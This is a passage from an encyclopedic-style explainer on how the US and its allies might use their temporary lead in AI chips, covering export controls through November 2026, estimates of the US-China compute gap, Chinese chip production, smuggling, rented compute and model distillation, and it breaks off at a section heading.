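# Strategies for using a temporary advantage in AI chips

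## What the chip advantage is and what people propose to do with it

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States and its allies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used this advantage to restrict what China can buy. Many analysts expect the advantage to weaken as China builds its own chip industry. Strategies for using this temporary advantage are proposals to gain something that will outlast it: a way to check how others use their chips, an international agreement on AI, or time to make the technology safer.

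### Why advanced AI takes so many chips

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model's output fits a huge body of examples. Almost all of this work is matrix multiplication, which can be split into pieces that run at the same time. An AI chip works through thousands of these pieces at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor.

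Even so, training a large model takes thousands of chips. A standard approximation is that a training run takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A good AI chip of 2023 performs perhaps $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, so a single chip would need about 2,850 years. Sixteen thousand chips, linked closely enough to work as one machine, would need about 65 days.

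This processing capacity is usually called compute, as is the amount of it that a training run uses. Developers also need compute for experiments and for running finished models for their users. A country short of chips can still produce good models, but it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer people. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies lacked the computing scale of their American competitors, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. He blamed export controls and weak, scarce Chinese chips, but also a shortage of capital, which chip policy does not explain.

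### Who can deny what to whom

Making advanced chips takes a long chain of firms. Some steps in the chain are chokepoints, where there are so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can refuse a customer who has nowhere else to buy. Chip leverage is the ability to change another actor's behaviour by granting, withholding or tracking chips or the tools that make them. This leverage can be no stronger than the chokepoints it relies on.

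Nvidia and a few other American firms design most of the world's AI chips and leave the manufacturing to others. The US government can ban sales of these chips to Chinese buyers, but it cannot stop Chinese firms from designing their own, as Huawei and Cambricon already do. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst, as saying that these two firms' processors could handle many inference tasks, meaning the running of existing models. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, but the claim is modest, since training frontier models is harder.

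Chipmaking equipment is a tighter chokepoint. Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Japanese and American firms dominate much of the rest of the equipment market. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, judge such equipment to be perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the competition. Xiang Ligang, another of the analysts in Tao's article, also named the most advanced lithography machines as China's remaining bottleneck. The weakness is probably real, since observers on both sides identify it.

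China has been barred from buying EUV machines since 2019. The older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines were still legal to sell to most Chinese factories in April 2026, and Esposito and Sergi report that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the year after. A sales ban would not remove the machines China already has, but those machines need repairs and upgrades, which ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron still supplied. Allied governments could therefore withhold repairs and upgrades as well as new machines.

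Chip fabrication depends mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. The Taiwanese government can stop TSMC from supplying Chinese customers, and so can the US government, because its foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, has used repeated DUV exposures to reach the 7-nanometre generation, several years behind TSMC. It has reportedly also made 5-nanometre chips, but at high cost and with few working chips per wafer. Tao gives SMIC's monthly capacity as about 1.12 million wafers (in eight-inch equivalents) at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That total includes wafers for older and simpler products, so it is weak evidence of SMIC's capacity to make AI chips.

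An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The South Korean and US governments can therefore restrict China's supply. Without this memory, even a well-designed Chinese processor is idle much of the time because data reaches it too slowly.

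The last step is the data centre, where thousands of chips share power, cooling and fast connections. Its operator can sell computing time to customers anywhere, so they can rent chips abroad instead of importing them. This is called remote access. For a government that wants leverage, one advantage of renting over selling is that the operator can cut off a customer, whereas exported chips are hard to recover.

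Every strategy below assumes that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan act together with the United States, because any one of them could restore access to the step in chip production that its firms control.

### Export controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking equipment or related services abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule of the present system on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and the use of chips in supercomputers. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) was one of two rules that tightened it a year later.

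The 2022 rule identified controlled chips partly by the speed of the links between them, and Nvidia responded with versions for China with slower links. The new rules replaced that test with one based on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. They also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop resale, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes.

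On 2 December 2024, BIS published two more rules and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that may not receive controlled goods without a licence (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). The same round of controls also covered high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

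The outgoing Biden administration issued the most far-reaching controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and, for the first time, controlled the parameters of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, but the older controls on China stayed, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains.

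The United States then began to bargain with its controls. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. It suspended the measure for a year after negotiations with China, according to Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, which opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200. Meanwhile, members of Congress sought tighter controls. That month the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access, and in April members introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China.

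By then, remote access had become a large gap in the export controls. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out, it did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that kept the chips and sold the computing time. Southeast Asian countries quickly moved up the ranks of importers of these chips.

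The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap with an interim final rule, which it announced on 15 November 2026 and put into force four days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre later takes on such a customer, its owner or operator must get a licence, and those already serving one had 90 days to get permission. Recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

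A data centre reaches the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and linked data centres count together. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far fewer than the 16,000 chips in the example above.

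The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that report their transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule now requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise, and leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer lacks US approval. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

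The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is weaker than its scope suggests. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the House bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this history. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered such services, and a court may have to choose between the two positions.

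China's Ministry of Commerce objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade. Later that month BIS added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*) and reportedly also held back servers bound for four Southeast Asian countries. A cloud executive quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* complained that the 90 days were already running and nobody knew how to apply for the new licence. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

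### The argument that the strategies share

All the strategies rest on the same reasoning. The United States and its allies are well ahead in AI chips, but their lead will shrink, so they should trade it, while it is still valuable, for something that keeps its value.

According to Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the AI developer Anthropic and many advocates of tight chip controls believe the United States has a limited window in which to use its compute lead, because full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, may be only months away. They also argue that if such systems are dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too, and that chip controls are a way to make that happen.

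Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, speaks for the opposite camp. He regards AI self-improvement as part of ordinary development. He expects tighter controls to speed up China's drive for self-reliance, and continued sales to keep it dependent on American compute. The two camps disagree partly about what makes the advantage shrink, but both assume it exists. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have at least six times the compute available to Chinese firms.

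The chip advantage will probably shrink, but it may not shrink steadily. The Straits Times reports that Chinese-made chips took nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, up from less than 10 per cent before controls tightened in 2023, when Nvidia alone held more than 90 per cent. The shift happened partly because customers could no longer buy the chips they wanted, so it is evidence that China's chip industry is growing, but not that China has as much compute as it would have had without the controls. Esposito and Sergi observe that hopes of freezing a capability gap with export restrictions have repeatedly proved optimistic.

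Governments could use the advantage to make verification possible, which means checking that another party keeps an agreement without having to trust its word. While a few companies make nearly all the chips, governments could have them record where each chip goes or add hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to chips that report or limit where or how they are used. Chips with these mechanisms would keep reporting after other suppliers caught up.

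The chip advantage could also help secure an agreement, because the side that holds it can offer access to chips or threaten to deny it. A country that expects to make its own chips in five years has more reason to accept terms now than it will have then. But once it can make its own chips, it may want to leave the agreement. Anyone who proposes this exchange has to explain what would make the country keep its promise after the leverage is gone.

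A third possible use of the advantage is to gain time for safety work. More compute can give one side a lead, the number of months by which its best models precede equally capable models on the other side. Developers who are nine months ahead could use six of those months for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research can keep up, and still finish first. This would permanently use up six months of their lead, though the research would last.

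### Two windows that close at different times

People who say the window is closing may mean either of two things. The window of advantage is the period in which one side is well ahead in chips. The window of control is the period in which governments, including China's, could still find and monitor most AI chips by acting together.

How long the United States keeps its lead over China in compute is a separate question from how long governments can keep track of AI chips. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute until 2035, but over those years new factories open in a dozen countries, millions of untracked chips are sold second-hand, and better methods let a few hundred chips do work that once took sixteen thousand. No group of governments could then say where the chips that matter are. If China instead catches up by 2030 with a handful of enormous, well-known factories and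 data centres, inspectors from both countries could still count the chips.

The Megaspeed case suggests that a large compute gap is poor evidence that the chips could be monitored. By Rhodium Group's figures, the United States is far ahead in compute, yet US officials were still investigating where some of the country's best chips had gone and who was using them.

The difference also affects who has a reason to hurry. A shrinking chip advantage puts pressure on Washington to act soon and gives Beijing a reason to wait. But if both governments might ever want to check on each other, they both lose as chips become harder to find, so even the one that is behind has some reason to negotiate early.

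## How large the advantage is and how fast it shrinks

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 5:1 to about 100:1. The estimates differ mostly because analysts count different things. Some compare the chips each country produces in a year, some the chips already installed, and some only the compute the leading AI developers can use.

### What each estimate counts

The American advantage over China is largest when measured by chip production. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, estimated that the United States had a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power. Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, cites IFP's figures for the year, which are the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares only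 Nvidia with Huawei and gets a ratio of about 25. That comparison leaves out the chips that Google and other American firms design for themselves, as well as Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

Chinese developers can use far more compute than Chinese factories supply. IFP lists four reasons: approved sales of American chips, smuggling, foreign foundries that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and remote access. It estimates that together these cut the advantage to a factor of about 10.

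A count of installed chips gives a lower ratio still. Mint's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at 15, which is five to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses a fivefold gap between the two countries. Installed chips include those that China bought before the controls tightened, so this ratio changes slowly when production changes.

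Neither country uses all its chips to develop frontier models, so the compute of the leading laboratories matters most in determining who trains the best model. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, IFP estimates the gap between the two countries' leading laboratories at a factor of about 16, even counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

| What the estimate counts | US compute as a multiple of China's | Source |
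|---|---|---|
| AI computing power produced in a year | 50–100 | IFP |
| Chips from Nvidia and Huawei only, 2026 | about 25 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of the leading laboratories, including rented compute | about 16 | IFP, reported in ChinaTalk |
| All compute a country can use, including rented and smuggled chips | about 10 | IFP |
| National share of the world's AI compute | about 5 | Mint |

The estimate of China's computing power is the less certain part of each ratio. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented capacity and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). The next day a colleague worked from estimates of the workloads that Chinese firms run and reached 2.8 million. The colleague already knew the first number and admitted to a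 good deal of guessing, so the agreement is limited evidence that either figure is right. IFP's forecast of October 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, is much higher: 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips.

The gap may not be shrinking. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites projections that large American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. Spending was growing by roughly 76 per cent a year in the United States and somewhat more than 80 per cent in China, so the ratio between them barely changes. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions also make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and it expects the gap to stay about the same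 size.

### From a compute gap to a lead in months

A ratio of chips does not show how many months ahead anyone is. To convert it, suppose that two laboratories differ only in compute and that the leader has $R$ times as much. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the quantity to follow is effective compute, which is hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If it grows by a factor $g$ each year at both laboratories, the trailing one reaches the leader's present level after $t$ months, where $g^{t/12} = R$. Solving for $t$ gives

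$$t = \frac{12 \ln R}{\ln g}$$

IFP estimates that a 16-fold gap should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies that $g$ is about 13. At that rate, a fivefold gap gives a lead of about 7.5 months and a threefold gap about 5. Each halving of the gap shortens the lead by a little over three months, whether the gap falls from 16 to 8 or from 4 to 2.

The formula is an illustration, and IFP used a different but closely related method. Heffernan says IFP worked from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and ChinaTalk adds that it used the historical relation between compute and capability. If ten times the compute adds $a$ points to the index, and the best models gain $b$ points a year, a gap of $R$ is worth $12\,a \log_{10} R / b$ months. This is the formula above with $g = 10^{b/a}$. The figure of 13 therefore summarises how scores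 have changed, and nobody measured it as the growth of a laboratory's compute.

It also does not quite fit another of IFP's numbers. In August IFP wrote that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. If the leading laboratories' hardware also only doubled each year, $g$ would be 20 and the 16-fold gap would be worth about 11 months. That is not a large correction. The assumption that the laboratories differ only in compute is more doubtful, because they also differ in staff, data and access to each other's work.

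This formula may overstate the lead when it is applied to national ratios. The AI Futures Project expects a fivefold national advantage to put China only three to six months behind, compared with the formula's 7.5 months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. If China gave most of its compute to one developer, that developer could be much closer to the best American laboratory than the national totals suggest.

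### The lag that Epoch AI measures

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. Release dates explain part of this variation. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that outsiders see progress only when a laboratory releases a model, so the measured gap moves in jumps. The gap also measures how long ago the leader performed as well as the follower does now. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast, which is less certain.

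The seven-month estimate probably understates the lead. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this difference, based on one author's judgement.

Other comparisons make the gap look tiny. War on the Rocks cites a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart on the Arena leaderboard in 2026, down from 17 per cent in 2023. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Heffernan gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would choose the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage difference between two scores means little, because the scale's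 zero point is arbitrary. Arena voters also judge ordinary conversations more often than the difficult tasks on which a lead would matter most.

If compute alone should give the United States a 13-month lead, Chinese developers must be recovering about six months in some other way. IFP attributes the recovery to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. It estimates the effect at about 6.5 months, calibrated on published evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on AI risk, compares this with giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This matches the formula, in which four times the chips would reduce a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one and shorten the lead by 6.5 months.

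This result depends on the observed lead being 6.5 months. If the real lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk's adjustment implies, then either compute alone gives a lead of more than 13 months or Chinese developers make up only about four months.

By November 2026 the lead seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that it could reach nine months, as controls on rented chips tightened and defences against distillation improved. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a different set of tests, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat.

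### Domestic chip production

China's own chips could eventually narrow the compute gap and, with it, the lead. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is only 6 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think-tank, deliberately assumed that Huawei would make more chips in 2026, two million, and also reached 4 per cent. It expected the share to fall to 2 per cent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production again.

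Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by market share. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 per cent of China's market in 2026, up from 45 per cent. TrendForce also expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by just over 83 per cent. If both figures cover the same chips, the market as a whole will shrink slightly.

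Sources disagree to some extent about the quality of Huawei's chips. AP's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that analysts see Huawei's Ascend 950 series as roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Memory bandwidth is probably one of them, since the better version of the chip roughly matches the H100 there. But it does arithmetic at half the speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022, and on paper at about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. The Institute for Progress expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. ServerNews reports that Huawei has since moved its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of that year.

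A company that launches a better chip sooner may still lack the parts to build many of them. The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will need stockpiled or smuggled stacks. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is projected to go from about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. However, only a fifth of its HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

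Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output, and hardly more than Huawei makes in 2026 with the help of foreign parts.

Fabrication yield, the share of chips that work, is another limit. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Center for a New American Security estimate that 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, against 90 per cent of TSMC's. Larger chips have lower yields. If defects fall at random with density $D$, the share of chips of area $A$ without a defect is $e^{-DA}$. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre chip would have a yield of about 12 per cent. This is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950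 from two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas the 910C, its best chip of the previous year, used two of about 665.

Better yields would not help much until more memory arrives. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei could make millions of AI processors a month from at most 20,000 wafers.

Lithography limits how good each chip can become. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects that without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade, and TSMC's chips will stay about twice as dense. Huawei plans to overcome this limit by stacking layers of processor, but its first AI chip built this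 way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers.

These limits will bind at different times. Nvidia's advantage in 2026 over chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is about 200-fold, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory advantage to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 but the advantage in compute per gigabyte to grow to ninefold, leaving an overall advantage of about 100-fold. Even in an optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, roughly a seventh of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

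So domestic production is unlikely to erode the compute gap much before 2028. The estimated order of magnitude of the gap seems reliable until then, since Epoch AI and the Council on Foreign Relations reached similar results from different assumptions. The estimate for 2030 is a rough calculation. If Nvidia made no further progress after 2028, which is unlikely, and the gap between laboratories shrank in line with the gap in production, a fall from 25-fold to sevenfold would shorten the US lead by about six months, according to the formula above.

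### Smuggling and remote access

Smuggled and rented chips have narrowed the compute gap much faster than Chinese-made chips have. Smuggling and renting shorten the lead only by supplying compute, so the formula gives a rough idea of their effect.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is fairly solid, while the rest depends on how much smuggling the authorities miss. IFP's more recent figure, in the Hindustan Times, is about a fifth of China's supply. The smaller share does not mean that smuggling declined, since a fifth of IFP's 4.6 million is more than 900,000. If China lost a third of its compute, the gap would widen by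 half, which would add about two months to the lead under the formula. Losing a fifth would add about one month.

Renting is harder to measure because the chips never enter China. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in August 2026, was trained on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, the model's developer, entirely unfounded.

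*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower figure more likely. IFP puts the amount at about a million in 2026. Before the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, IFP expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, almost a third of China's compute. If China lost all 2.8 million, the gap would widen by almost half and the American lead would grow by nearly two months.

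The effect on particular companies could be much larger than this national average. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu, another leading developer, had already delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push it into 2027. Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips, whereas Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of their own. Rented compute is therefore the least dependable part of China's supply, though Chinese customers may find other data centres in countries where American officials have not yet looked.

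### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a model that takes 16,000 chips today would take 1,600 next year. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could then match today's best model in about 14 months without adding chips.

When both sides improve equally fast, the ratio between their compute stays the same, but the lead in months shrinks as $g$ rises, because $g$ is in the denominator of the formula. A 16-fold gap is a lead of 13 months if $g$ is 13, and of fewer than 10 if $g$ is 30. Algorithmic progress therefore shortens the lead even if no Chinese laboratory copies anything and no chip gets past export controls. It can instead lengthen the lead if American laboratories keep their improvements to themselves, since their advantage in effective compute is then larger than their advantage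 in chips.

AI laboratories cannot keep new methods secret for long. Epoch AI describes how methods spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and rivals who reconstruct results from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories released their own. Knowing that something is possible also helps competitors decide where to put their effort.

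The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, so the direction of its effect is clearer than the size. IFP says only that training efficiency may be growing at least tenfold a year, and no estimate separates the improvements that everyone soon shares from those that remain private.

### Fast-following

Distillation is the best-documented kind of fast-following, the progress a trailing developer makes thanks to the leader. The developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and, where possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation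 and called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

None of this shows how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed and finds that their impact was very mixed. It argues that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which many models can do. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a useful start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's architecture.

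IFP's 6.5 months is therefore the least certain of the main numbers. The similar figure IFP used in August, about seven months, came from American industry, and American developers have an interest in a high estimate. Followers also have advantages besides distillation. ChinaTalk points out that specialised datasets and training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, become much cheaper a few months after the leading laboratories buy them. A follower that waits can pay perhaps a tenth of the price. It can also steal model weights, the trained parameters.

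Fast-following shortens the lead without changing the compute gap. A growing chip industry could allow China to overtake the United States, but a developer that relies on copying the leader's models can only stay close behind, and it would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. Fast-following reduces the lead by a roughly constant number of months for as long as the developer has access to the leader's work.

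That access is narrowing. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims that early evidence shows new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says that testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Both figures are the companies' own, and Anthropic expects attackers to adapt. Programming is especially hard to protect. A model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to reveal its actions, even if it hides its reasoning, and the customer can run the code to check whether the result was worth copying.

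Compute controls and defences against distillation also reinforce each other. According to IFP, a small model learns less from a large model than another large model would, so a developer short of chips gains less from the same stolen answers. The months of advantage attributed to each cause therefore should not be added together.

### Whether scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more inventive

Critics of export controls often argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to find better methods, and there is some evidence for this. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, conclude that export controls pushed DeepSeek to optimise its use of memory and use synthetic data, and that limited compute probably encouraged some of its innovations.

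A scarcity of chips would shorten the American lead only if Chinese laboratories found improvements faster than American ones, or found improvements that helped them more. ChinaTalk reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect faster innovation from laboratories with less compute. It adds that American laboratories can run more experiments. DeepSeek's efficiency gains also spread to its American competitors, and a method that halves the compute needed for training gives the same proportional benefit to a company with sixteen times the chips.

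Methods for getting more out of Huawei's chips are an exception, because they are of little use to anyone who can buy Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could help Huawei improve its software in this way, much as American laboratories helped Nvidia. So far the effort has slowed them down. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

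The famous examples are also a biased sample, because a laboratory that runs short of compute and achieves nothing gets little attention. The rule of November 2026 is a somewhat better test, since it took compute away from several laboratories at once. The early signs are of delay. Besides the problems at Zhipu, the Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president has said training of its Hunyuan models will slow down. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the loss of chips caused.

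## Whether withholding chips or selling them makes the advantage last longer

Since 2022 the United States has moved back and forth between two ways of preserving its chip advantage. One is denial, or withholding advanced chips so that China has less compute. The other is to sell China good chips but not the best ones, so that its developers keep depending on American suppliers. Supporters of both policies say they want the advantage to last, but they disagree about how Chinese chipmakers will respond.

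### Denial and dependence

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued for withholding chips in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in October 2025. He said the measure that matters is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. Huawei can link many weak chips together only if it can make them, and he thought it was probably stuck at the 7-nanometre generation. If so, Huawei cannot replace the chips that Washington withholds, and the compute gap widens. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

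Jensen Huang argues for selling because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei or Cambricon instead. Their money pays for better chips, and their programmers adapt their software to those chips, which makes switching easier for the next customer. If Nvidia can sell in China, its competitors there lose the money and the programmers, and the US government can still threaten to cut off sales.

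The Trump administration adopted a version of this argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling the H200 while withholding the newer Blackwell chips could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this a shift from strict exclusion to managed access.

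Every chip sold to China narrows the compute gap immediately, while any slowdown that sales cause in Chinese chip production comes later. China's dependence on US chips is also hard to use as leverage, because it works only if Beijing believes that Washington might cut off the supply, and that belief is Beijing's best reason to build its own chips.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

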